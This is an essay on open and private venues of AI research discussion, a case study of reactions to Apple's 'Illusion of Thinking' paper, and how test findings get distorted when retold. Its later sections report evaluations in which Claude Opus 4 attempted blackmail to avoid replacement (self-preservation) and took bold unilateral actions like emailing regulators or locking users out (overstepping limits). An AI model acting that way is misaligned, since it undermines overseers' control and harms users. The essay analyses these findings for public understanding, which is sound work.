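Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models for anyone to download. Companies such as Meta had developed their models with little outside help and released them only at the end.

Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) spoke to the leaders of three volunteer AI communities for *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*. The leaders said that many members "lurk", or read without posting. They did not mind this, since lurking is a safe way to find out what a community is like. But it means that the number of people on a server is a poor guide to how many work on its projects.

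### How EleutherAI began

EleutherAI, a research group that works mainly on a public Discord server, comes closest to being open in all four ways. By the summer of 2020, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model far larger than any the public could download, but was letting only selected people use it. EleutherAI (2021) recalls that the project started on somebody else's server, when one member commented on a paper that almost made it seem possible to train very large models and another replied, "this but unironically".

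Connor Leahy, one of the group, still had access to Google's AI chips from an earlier project on GPT-2. The group filled their host server's channels with messages about the plan, then decided to get their own server. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it that July as LibreAI, and soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. According to the paper *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields.

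EleutherAI needed text to train a model on, and OpenAI had not released its own training text. Volunteers spent months assembling the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, and published a paper on it on New Year's Day 2021. The next day the group announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, in which neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave would supply the chips, and EleutherAI would thank it prominently, try to make a smaller version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

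EleutherAI released its first GPT-Neo models in March 2021. They had been ready for months, but the group hadn't expected many people to care about such small models. People did care, and the group released the larger GPT-J soon afterwards. GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights, followed in early 2022 and, according to EleutherAI, was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world.

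The group's most lasting product may be the LM Evaluation Harness, software that runs the same tests on different language models so that people can compare the results. An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that thousands of users depended on it. Bigger models have long since overtaken GPT-NeoX-20B, but researchers outside AI companies still need a common way to test the models they can get.

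### From a remark to a paper

EleutherAI's discussions are public by default. Every member can read every room except a few for administrators and moderators, and the only requirement for membership is joining the server. Phang and colleagues, who belong to the group, compare it to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to people working. The group also holds few video calls, and typed conversations leave a record that someone on the other side of the world can search and read the next day.

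A project often starts when someone in one of the rooms suggests an experiment, prompted by a new paper or a question left over from earlier work. That person usually runs the first tests alone. If the idea attracts interest, they recruit volunteers, and once they know what the project requires, they can ask for time on EleutherAI's shared computers. The project may also get its own room, where members coordinate and other people drop in to check on progress and sometimes fix a problem. At the end, the group announces the resulting paper, model or software to the whole server.

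One of the best examples began in January 2021, when two members, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide, tried to reproduce AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their room attracted biologists and chemists as well as programmers, and by June it had enough members to become a separate server. That server became OpenBioML, a community for people who work on AI and biology. EleutherAI later gave computing time and technical help to OpenFold, another project to reproduce AlphaFold2. Unlike the first project, OpenFold produced a paper.

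Phang and colleagues think discussion improves when experiments can follow quickly, because people take an idea more seriously if somebody may test it next week. This is plausible, but they don't say how many suggestions nobody pursued, and in a busy chat room there were probably many.

Contributors also don't always get to make decisions. EleutherAI's staff keep the final say over the Evaluation Harness and the software for training GPT-NeoX, because a careless change could break other people's work. They are much more relaxed about new projects, and may ask the person who suggests one to lead it if no staff member has time.

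### Alignment on the server

EleutherAI has been interested in the dangers of AI since it began. Its members argued that outsiders could not study the risks of large language models without access to one, and that companies had a financial reason to play down the risks. The same models help people who have no interest in safety, so the argument depends on how much good research access makes possible.

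The server has channels for discussing technical alignment and commenting on new papers. By 2022 it also had reading groups for beginners, one of which used a curriculum adapted from a Cambridge course on AI safety. Members turned some of their discussions into a post on the Alignment Forum, which presented their early ideas about how alignment changes as models get larger. They described the post as their first contribution to the wider alignment community.

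Shivanshu Purohit heard about EleutherAI on another Discord server, watched for a while out of curiosity, and began to focus on AI safety for the first time because other members took it so seriously. By 2023 Purohit was helping to run the organisation. A visitor quoted in the first-year retrospective found the server's mixture of subjects "unexpectedly terrifying", because members chatted as happily about AI taking the Earth apart as about a good test result.

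### The drawbacks of working in public

Phang and colleagues acknowledge three problems. One is that volunteers join a project full of enthusiasm, then do less and less or deliver their part late. In 2022 the group's answer was mostly that it had been lucky with its volunteers so far and would have to find better ways to reward them.

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute and began paying contributors, having concluded that most people could not keep doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour job. By then, more than 20 regular contributors were working on research full time. The funders included Hugging Face, Stability AI and CoreWeave, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Leahy and Black had left to start Conjecture, an alignment company, and other members had founded organisations of their own.

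Salaries solve the problem for the people who receive them, and I would be surprised if the institute had lasted without any. They don't help anyone else on the server, and they make the group depend on donors, some of which sell AI products. Masakhane's experience suggests that the problem is general. This volunteer community, which works on African languages, hired a community manager because the volunteers doing the job kept moving on.

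A summer programme that EleutherAI ran in 2025 for people who wanted to get into research provides some evidence about how quickly people leave. The idea came from a conversation in the server's off-topic room. In its retrospective, EleutherAI says it expected about 100 applications and got more than 500. It accepted 142 people, and 99 of them, or 70%, were still active at the end. Two of the 12 projects stopped after a week, while others led to at least four workshop papers. Keeping 70% of unpaid participants is a good result, but the organisers had selected them and the programme was short. The organisers expected to keep fewer the following year.

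Someone can also take an idea from a public room and publish it without giving credit. A well-funded laboratory may finish the experiment before the volunteers who thought of it. EleutherAI has tried to protect its members by writing blog posts about findings that never became papers and by citing its own tweets. It admits that this doesn't always work, but considers the loss acceptable given how much it gains from working in public.

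That is probably right for the group as a whole, but less obviously right for each member, because the people with the least to show for their work so far most need the credit. A message on a server is dated, so its author can prove who had the idea first, but an outsider who has never seen the server won't know there is anything to cite.

The hardest problem is that a member may post something dangerous. EleutherAI carefully considers the risks before it releases a model, but it can't do the same for every message, so it relies on members to be responsible. This is the weakest of its three answers, because new members may not know what the others consider irresponsible, and people can remember a message after a moderator deletes it.

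Most of what people say on the server is presumably harmless, and much of it concerns papers that anyone can read. But EleutherAI is currently trying to develop safeguards that keep working when someone with full access to a model tries to remove them, and it is hard to discuss such safeguards well without discussing how to remove them. A private room where a few people could look at sensitive findings first would help. The server already has private rooms for moderators, so this would be a small exception to its rule.

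### EleutherAI in 2026

EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It has not grown much since becoming an institute, and it may have fewer people working full time than in 2023. It still publishes training data and models, but it spends more of its time studying how models learn, what goes on inside them and how they misbehave, for example by deceiving or flattering users. It also runs a programme with the safety organisation FAR.AI on making open models safer from the first stage of training.

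EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month, so most people active on the server are neither staff nor regular volunteers. It also counts over 150 community researchers and says EleutherAI has distributed more than $1 million to community projects.

In 2023 the institute promised not to restrict access to the server, and anyone can still join and read it. However, the institute now asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe, and it has become harder for beginners to contribute. In 2022, members had described newcomers with almost no background in computer science who were leading projects within weeks. Someone like that today might do better to apply to the summer programme, which turned down most of its applicants in 2025. I think this is a reasonable trade-off for keeping experts in the conversation, since they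 would probably leave if they had to answer the same basic questions every day.

### BigScience and LAION

Phang and colleagues contrast EleutherAI with BigScience, a volunteer project that ran from 2021 to 2022 and trained the large multilingual language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. They describe BigScience's Slack as invitation-only and closed to non-participants, but Ding and colleagues list BigScience among communities that were open to anyone interested.

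BigScience was easy to join, but nobody could read its Slack discussions without joining. The organisers first approached 200 to 300 people and then issued an open invitation, which attracted about 1,000. According to *BLOOM* (2022), more than 1,200 people eventually registered and got access to the project's discussions. Even participants could see only some of the Slack. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *BigScience* that most conversations took place on Hugging Face's company Slack, where volunteers were guests with access to the rooms of the working groups they had joined.

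The project's working documents were much more open. By default, anyone could read them, but only members of the relevant group could edit them. People held long discussions in the comments, so outsiders could follow much of the reasoning without an invitation. Contributors also made many technical decisions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code.

At BigScience, too, most people who registered made no traceable contribution. Akiki and colleagues mapped 308 participants who had made at least one, about a quarter of those who registered. Some of the others may have helped in meetings without leaving a trace. Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 employees working on the project full time, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. The EleutherAI developer interviewed by Linåker and colleagues thought that BigScience's committees took too long and produced compromises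 rather than agreement. The developer had reason to favour EleutherAI's different way of working, but coordinating 30 working groups across the world's time zones must have been slow.

LAION, a group known for its huge collections of images, had a public Discord server in 2022 but did much of its research in private threads and on a second, private server until the work was ready to show. Working in private reduces the risk that someone will take an idea and gives researchers time to find their own mistakes. But visitors to the public server may think they are seeing all of the research.

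| Where people talked | Who could join | Who could read | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's Discord | Anyone | Any member, except in a few administrative rooms | Anyone in 2022, though EleutherAI now asks learners mainly to observe |
| BigScience's Slack | People who accepted an invitation | Participants, in their own groups' rooms | The same participants |
| BigScience's documents | Nobody had to join | Anyone, by default | Members of the relevant working group |
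| LAION's private Discord | People LAION let in | Its members | Its members |

### Servers devoted to AI safety

Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, has a Discord server where viewers discuss the subject and volunteers work on AISafety.info, which answers common questions about it. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities* rates the server "very active" but doesn't include a member count.

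The website is the server's main product, and the process of writing it is unusually open. Each answer has a button that opens the text as a shared document, where any reader can suggest a change. The volunteers have also collected questions from beginners on the EA Forum. The project is very short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an appeal by Stampy's AI Safety Info (Stampy is the site's chatbot), asked for $40,000 to pay for three or four more months of work, and had raised $395 by May 2026. The team had already halved its spending to about $6,000 a month. Having many active volunteers evidently doesn't remove the need for paid staff, as EleutherAI had found three years earlier.

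Apart Research uses Discord for short events rather than as a permanent laboratory. Teams spend a weekend on a research problem, either online or at one of its local sites, and can ask experts questions on the event's server. The best teams then get four to six weeks of help developing a proposal, and some go on to a four-to-six-month fellowship in which they try to write a paper.

By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in Apart Research's 45 events and submitted 485 reports. Apart's 105 fellows had published 22 peer-reviewed papers. One of these, a test of whether language models manipulate their users, was among the top 1.8% of papers accepted at ICLR, a leading AI conference. By early 2026, more than 6,000 people had taken part in the events.

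These figures come from an organisation that was asking for donations, but they still show that few participants get as far as publishing, with about one publication for every 22 reports. Apart says it intends this, because it would rather spend its money on the most promising people than help everyone a little. The events may still be worthwhile for the others. At a site in Bogotá, 33 people came on the first day of one event and 25 of them submitted a report, although most had never done any AI safety research. The totals don't show whether reports written in a weekend are any good.

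### When server talk gets out

Conversations on a server sometimes reach people who have never joined it. For its issue on 10 and 11 February 2026, the newsletter AINews (2026) checked 7,988 messages in 256 rooms on 24 Discord servers, along with hundreds of Twitter accounts, and estimated that this would save a reader almost 11 hours. Readers can also search past issues on its website.

This partly makes up for how hard it is to search Discord from outside, but only for the few messages that the newsletter mentions. It also means that people outside a server may read what its members write there. Phang and colleagues say that EleutherAI's members are willing to share guesses, failed experiments and practical details because the atmosphere is informal. They might be less willing if they expected their guesses to appear in a newsletter.

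### Private chats and documents

Outsiders can't tell how much of the AI safety debate takes place in company Slacks and private group chats because they can't see the messages. It is easier to find out why researchers like these chats.

One safety researcher told LessWrong users that writing comments there took far more effort than talking to people. During a disagreement about a post, the researcher and another user had switched to private messages, and the researcher guessed that they understood each other about five times faster than they would have in the comments. The researcher credited mostly the quick replies and, to a lesser extent, the privacy. People expect a public comment to have some depth and justify each claim, but in private the two had to explain only the points on which they disagreed.

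Quick replies are a strong argument for chat but a weaker one for closed chat, because public servers offer them too. Privacy still helps when someone wants to try out a half-formed idea or admit confusion without an audience. Another reason the researcher stayed away from the forum was that few people there shared their general view of AI safety, while the researcher already had colleagues who did.

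Companies have stronger reasons to keep discussions private. They don't want competitors to learn how they train their models, and they presumably can't let strangers read messages about customers or security. Some compromise by showing unfinished work to a few outsiders. For instance, Hugging Face gave several start-ups an early version of a small language model and used their comments to improve it before the public release.

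Teams sometimes use closed workspaces for reasons other than secrecy. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, told Linåker and colleagues that the team used an internal system because of China's internet firewall. The team uploaded its work to public sites about once a week, so outsiders could see the results fairly soon but not the conversations that led to them.

Shared documents fall between a private chat and a publication. An author can send a draft to five people who know the subject, and they can object to a particular sentence without embarrassing anyone. This must prevent a lot of mistakes. But once the author resolves a comment, readers of the final version can't tell that an expert had doubts about that sentence. BigScience and AISafety.info show that public documents can also be useful in this way, though people may be more polite when anyone can read their comments.

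Outsiders probably miss the record of what didn't work more often than anything else. Papers seldom describe failed experiments, so if researchers discuss them only in private, other people will waste time on the same ideas. Outsiders also can't correct a mistake that everyone in the chat has made, or tell how independent people's opinions are. Five researchers who say the same thing on X may have reached that view separately, or they may have talked each other into it in a group chat the day before. Separately, there are allegations that people use such chats to amplify particular posts.

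Private conversations hurt newcomers in a different way, because newcomers seldom know the people who could let them in. The researcher who had switched to private messages agreed that they were bad for newcomers, and posted a summary of the discussion afterwards. Another LessWrong user wanted people to publish the whole conversation, so that others could ask questions and spot errors that both sides had missed. The researcher doubted that even they could follow the original messages two months later. A summary is therefore more useful to most readers, but it won't show them errors that its author missed.

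Often nobody writes a summary. In an EA Forum thread for beginners, someone asked why people who worry about AI say so little about exactly how it would destroy the world. One person replied that they could think of several ways but wouldn't share them, because the information might be dangerous. A physicist objected that people wouldn't be convinced without a realistic scenario. Another participant had been meaning to write one for two years, and suggested a group video call because it would be easier than writing a post. Eight people said they were interested, and one of them later asked whether the call had happened.

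## The trade-off between speed, reach and depth

Two researchers in a private chat can be both quick and thorough, but hardly anyone else benefits. Posts on X are quick and can reach a huge audience, while forum posts offer more depth to fewer people. These examples don't show that speed, reach and depth always come at each other's expense, or that the debate suffers because its fastest channels also reach the most people.

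The argument against fast channels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Early responses to a result get most of the attention.
2. People write early responses before they have read the work.
3. Later and better analysis reaches fewer people.
4. People who have not read the work therefore form the common view of it.

The argument for these channels is that they let anyone review a new paper publicly as soon as it appears. A journal or conference usually sends a paper to a few reviewers and waits months for their reports. A preprint discussed on X may have thousands of readers in its first week, and only one of them has to notice a mistake. A short post can also prompt someone to write a long analysis.

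A paper Apple released in June 2025 is a good test of both arguments, because critics responded within days and other researchers later repeated some of the experiments.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They worried that these models had already seen many standard mathematics problems in training, so they instead chose four puzzles that they could make bigger without changing the rules.

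In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacked blocks.

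The models had to list every move and could not run code. The researchers collected 25 attempts from each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped with medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them a correct method to follow made little difference.

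The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledged that puzzles are only a narrow slice of reasoning, but did so in a section after the conclusion. Gary Marcus, who had argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly, promoted the paper on X, on Substack and in the *Guardian*.

### What critics found within days

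Lawrence Chan works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. He normally avoided commenting in public on new papers, but a tweet by Marcus changed his mind. He read the paper and Marcus's essay about it, reran the Tower of Hanoi test and wrote a 4,000-word post for LessWrong, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. He finished the draft late on 10 June, less than a week after the paper came out, then waited for feedback before posting it.

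Chan found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say the solution was too long to write out, give the correct algorithm, and then list the wrong moves without any working. This suggests that the models wrote less on harder puzzles simply because they did not work through such long solutions. Apple's researchers had treated the drop in length as a sign of a fundamental limit, and Chan thought they could not have read the models' output very carefully.

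River Crossing had a worse problem. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The paper gave three as the capacity for all the larger puzzles, so the models had apparently scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved.

However, a commenter on Chan's post had noticed a passage in the appendix implying that the researchers knew a boat for three was enough for at most five pairs. Chan replied that he had skimmed that passage and that the commenter's reading was more natural than his own. If the researchers had used a bigger boat, the puzzles were solvable and the mistake was in the description.

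Shojaee and colleagues later revised the paper and responded to their critics. They dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that the bigger boat changes the problem too much, but did not say which boat they had originally used. They thought their main findings still held, because the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

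Some critics had suspected that the failures were bad luck, because language models choose words partly at random and a long list of moves gives them many chances to choose badly. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by turning off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles. With randomness, it had solved 18.2% of them and failed completely at nine disks.

Critics did roughly what peer review is meant to do. Within a week they found a serious flaw and a plausible alternative explanation, which led to changes in the paper and new experiments. But nobody was responsible for checking the whole paper. Chan didn't have time to examine the checkers and blocks puzzles, and most of the argument was about the other two puzzles. A journal editor could have asked someone to check the less interesting parts.

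### A joke with equations

Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy had Claude Opus 4 write most of a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, dated 10 June. The first version listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as first author. Lawsen removed the name from a later version because arXiv does not allow AI systems as authors, and said in a footnote that Claude had done enough to deserve authorship.

Many people took the reply for a serious refutation. On 13 June, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website about AI, presented Lawsen and C. Opus as critics trying to debunk Apple's paper, and noted that C. Opus "may refer to Claude Opus". Three days later the technology site Fudzilla (2025) praised Lawsen's "surgical precision". The blogger codepydog called the reply "an important commentary paper".

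The reply was convincing partly because some of it was right. Lawsen had noticed the impossible River Crossing puzzles, and had also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, reporting "very high accuracy" from only a few trials. Writing that program is much easier than listing 32,767 moves, because the program is well known and the models had probably seen it in training.

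The most important error in the first version of the reply was the assumption that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves so far after every move. Under that assumption, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) grows with the square of the number of moves. Listing each move once takes about 10 tokens per move. The models in question could write at most about 64,000 tokens. The table applies the two formulas, leaving out any other text the model writes.

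| Disks | Moves | Tokens if the model lists each move once | Tokens if it repeats the list after every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 83,865,600 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335,503,360 |

Under the mistaken assumption about how token use grows, models would run out of tokens at seven disks, about where they began to fail, so the calculation seemed to explain Apple's result. Under the correct assumption, they have enough tokens for 12 disks, so a shortage can't explain failures at eight. Readers pointed out the error, and Lawsen corrected it. Many had blamed the AI for the mistakes, but Lawsen says that Claude's draft had used the right kind of growth and that a human who read the draft suggested the wrong one.

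In the corrected version, Lawsen argued that the models had chosen to stop early. This fits what Chan saw at nine disks and above. It fits less well with Apple's finding that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, although a model that had stopped working carefully might also make that kind of mistake.

Lawsen later said the paper was meant as obvious satire. In an extract that Kellogg shared on Bluesky, Lawsen recalled learning from a researcher that people regularly submit work of about this quality to conferences. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," Lawsen wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen found going viral "kind of scary".

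### Who had read the paper?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the attention went to the earliest responses. X's For You feed leaves out older posts, so it must favour early responses. But Marcus published *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* after the first wave of criticism, and says in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that about 90,000 people read it. That is Marcus's own count, and some of those people may only have opened the page. Still, it suggests that a famous author can reach a large audience without being first.

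The premise that people respond before reading mostly doesn't hold in this case, at least for the people others quoted. An X user called scaling01 had already rerun the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by the time Lawsen's reply appeared. Chan reran it too. The blogger Simon Willison admitted, when linking to Marcus's essay, that he had skimmed the paper. Responding before reading was probably more common among those who merely passed the criticisms on.

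Not having read a paper isn't always a problem. One commenter thanked Chan, saying they hadn't read Apple's paper, didn't intend to, and would otherwise have counted it as slight evidence for their own doubts about language models. They became better informed without reading it. Nearly everyone has to rely on others for nearly every paper, so the argument's conclusion could be true without doing any harm. The harm comes when people rely on someone who hasn't checked, or can't tell whether that person has.

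Another commenter worried that ordinary people would never see Chan's post. That is probably right, but The Decoder summarised it for a wider audience in the article that also reported Lawsen's joke. Fast responses also led to slower work. Gorelik (2025), in *How Sausages Are Made (and How a Vibe Research Was Born)*, says that Apple's paper and Lawsen's reply prompted a research project on an idea the author had been considering for months.

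Later work was not reliably better, however. One of the most useful studies, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), came out in July and repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. With a boat for four, though, adding pairs makes the puzzle longer but not much harder, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

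For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked the model for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. It still failed at about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth. Apple's critics were therefore right about River Crossing, but answer length could not fully explain the failures in the Tower of Hanoi. Yet a version of the study dated September still described Lawsen as leading the defence of reasoning models and did not mention a joke.

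In October 2025, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al.) repeated the mistaken estimate that tokens grow with the square of the number of moves, citing Lawsen. The paper's own experiment should have raised doubts about this estimate, since no model ran out of tokens even with a limit of 30,000. Its main finding was that models failed sooner when they made one move at a time and were shown the result. The researchers ran each test only once.

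The joke was still fooling people in November, when Shin (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wrote up a discussion at a machine learning journal club in Austin and mistook the reply for research by Anthropic staff. A colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake, and Shin added a prominent correction six days after publication. Shin's group had read Apple's paper closely enough to object that it tested only one puzzle with the method supplied (the revised version tests two).

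All of these people had read Apple's paper and none was in a hurry, but they hadn't checked where the reply came from or whether Lawsen had changed it. Readers may trust a claim more in an academic paper with a proper citation than on X, even if the claim started as a joke.

### What reasoning models do now

The models Apple tested are long out of date, but later ones have trouble with the same kind of task. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grows.

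*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same pattern when models had to list the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, but attributed it to small random errors that build up, not to a failure of reasoning. For example, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same.

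Errors of this kind can be overcome. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. Tools also help. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested the models Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on a different problem that also requires many exact steps. At the greatest depth without tools, one model got 1 answer in 100 right and the other got none. With a tool for running code, accuracy was 88%.

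Apple's researchers had ruled out tools on purpose, comparing themselves to a teacher who makes students integrate by hand to see whether they understand. That is a fair reason to run the experiment, but Chan had a good objection to the conclusion. People use AI systems with tools, so it is odd to judge what such systems can ever do by testing one part alone. Models have since found new mathematical proofs, including the one that opened *Import AI 480*. Apple's researchers found a limit on models' ability to carry out long procedures exactly and unaided, but it has not stopped models from reasoning well about much harder problems.

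### Law or habit?

Some of the trade-off is unavoidable. Rerunning an experiment takes longer than giving an opinion about it, and more people will read a 280-character post than a 4,000-word one. But the necessary delay can be short. Chan's post, written within a week, is at least as careful as most of what people wrote months later. For a paper that anyone can test on a public model, a delay of a few days may provide most of the benefit of a much longer one.

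Links are the easiest way to add depth to a fast message, but they help only if someone follows them and knows what to look for. Anyone who shared Lawsen's reply could have opened it and checked the arithmetic. Links work better when they lead to a particular page. Chan and the commenter settled most of their disagreement about the boat in a few short replies because each could point to the passage they had in mind.

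Summaries by the authors are quick and reach people early, but authors favor their own results. Apple's abstract mentions a "complete accuracy collapse" but omits that the models had no tools. The researchers could have written: "Without running code, the reasoning models we tested could rarely write out a correct Tower of Hanoi solution with nine or more disks." That is less than half the length of an ordinary post on X, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the conditions. But X ranks posts by predicted reactions, and this sentence would probably have spread less widely than the title "The Illusion of Thinking". Authors who include the conditions may have to accept a smaller audience.

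Writers can also state how much they have checked. Willison said he had "skimmed the paper", and Chan listed the puzzles he had not examined. VentureBeat told readers that its staff were not machine learning researchers and could not say whether Apple was wrong. Such notes take seconds to write and help people who won't read the paper decide whom to rely on. Lawsen's reply needed a note too, to say that it was a joke.

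## How test findings lose their conditions when retold

Apple's researchers left the ban on running code out of their abstract, so people who read only the abstract could not have passed it on. The ban was a condition, a feature of an experiment's set-up without which its finding does not hold. People also drop conditions later, when they shorten a finding for a post, a headline or a talk. This may cause a distortion, a change during retelling in what people take the finding to show.

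### What counts as distortion

Suppose researchers give an AI model only two options, accepting its replacement or blackmailing an engineer, and it chooses blackmail in 84 of 100 runs. "With no better option, the model usually chose blackmail" is a simplification. It leaves out the number and most of the set-up, but people will still expect roughly the right behaviour from the model. "The model blackmails people 84% of the time" is a distortion, because people will expect the model to threaten ordinary users.

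Leaving out a test's conditions is different from honest disagreement, in which two people may know the whole set-up but one finds the result frightening and the other finds it unsurprising. It is also different from invention, such as claiming that the model had threatened a customer when the researchers found no such thing.

Distortion takes four main forms in this debate:

- Someone drops a condition, so that behaviour under special instructions sounds like normal behaviour.
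- Someone reports a test as an event, so that a fictional engineer sounds like a real victim.
- Someone turns the rate in one scenario into a general rate.
- Someone treats "contrived" as if it meant "debunked", so that an artificial test seems to have found nothing.

### The whistleblowing post

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sam Bowman, one of its alignment researchers, wrote a 34-post thread on X about how the company had tested the model. In one post, Bowman advised people to be careful about telling Opus to "be bold" or "take initiative" when it had access to real-world tools. In the next, Bowman wrote that if Opus thought a user was, for example, faking data in a drug trial, it might contact the press or regulators, try to lock the user out of systems, or do all of these.

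Anyone who read both posts would have known that the instruction to take initiative was a condition of the test. But the second post seemed complete on its own, so it was easy to share without the first.

The table compares Bowman's wording with that of the system card, with a one-line summary by Willison, who also quoted the card, and with an angry reply on X that VentureBeat reported.

| Wording | Instructions and tools | What the user is doing | What the model does |
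|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Something like "take initiative", and access to a command line | "Egregious wrongdoing" | Frequently takes "very bold action", such as emailing the media and police |
| Bowman's first post, read alone | No special instructions, though it mentions command-line tools | Something "egregiously immoral" | Contacts the press or regulators, or tries to lock the user out of relevant systems |
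| Bowman's revised post | An "unusual but not super exotic" style of prompt, and unlimited tools | Something "egregiously evil" | Tries to report it by email |
| Willison's summary | "Take initiative" | Behaving "atrociously" | "Snitches" |
| Angry reply | None | "Something illegal" | Calls the police, or locks users out of their own computers |

Willison's summary is about as short as the angry reply but keeps the most important condition. It omits the tools, but most people can guess that a model needs them to email a regulator. The angry reply leaves out the special instructions and widens "egregiously immoral" to "illegal", which could include a parking offence. It also mentions the police, who do not appear in Bowman's post, though the system card does mention law enforcement.

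VentureBeat at first called the behaviour a "feature", then corrected the word because nobody had designed the behaviour. The article still called it a "ratting" mode, which sounds like something Anthropic built, although it gave the conditions in the same sentence: certain circumstances and enough permissions. In *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, Dubach thought that most of the outrage came from people misunderstanding these conditions. Dubach also described an experiment by Willison in which nearly all the models tested reported evidence of fraud when they had an email tool. One critic had written that the episode made them root a bit more for OpenAI, but the behaviour was a poor reason to prefer one company to another.

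Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context. The revised version also depends on the earlier post, because it refers to "this kind of" prompting style without describing it. But a screenshot of the revised version at least shows that there is a condition.

Bowman added that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage" and required "very unusual instructions". This probably overcorrected, making the instructions sound rarer than they were. Bowman had just called the prompts "not super exotic", and in the system card Anthropic advised users to be careful with instructions like these, which would be pointless if ordinary users never gave them.

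### The first blackmail reports

Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic described tests in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It was also told to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails said that its replacement was more capable but shared its values. It did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values. Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, and that the researchers had designed the scenario so that its only options were to blackmail someone or accept being replaced.

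On X, Bowman kept a brief version of the condition, writing that people could put the model in situations where it would attempt blackmail, and that such behaviour was now "delicate and difficult to elicit". The Decoder's headline, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, presented the test as a real event, although the article made clear that the threats were simulated. Fortune (2025) also left the condition out of its headline, but its article explained that the model had "only two real options".

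Improve the News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests* presented two reactions. One was alarm that the system resorts to blackmail "84% of the time to avoid being shut down", which treats the rate in one version of the test as a general rate. The other was dismissive, on the grounds that researchers had designed extreme scenarios to produce behaviour that would not occur in normal use. The second is closer to the system card, but a test of extreme scenarios can't show that the behaviour would never occur in normal use.

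Notebookcheck both played down the blackmail finding and overstated its importance. It described the blackmail as a "brittle corner case", then presented its frequency as a reason for the strict safeguards that Anthropic had applied to the model. Those safeguards were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as The Decoder explained, and had little to do with blackmail.

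### What the 96% measures

In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Each model again read a fictional company's emails, this time as an assistant called Alex. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests, but the company had adopted a more global outlook and planned to replace Alex with a system that shared it. The executive responsible for the change was having an affair.

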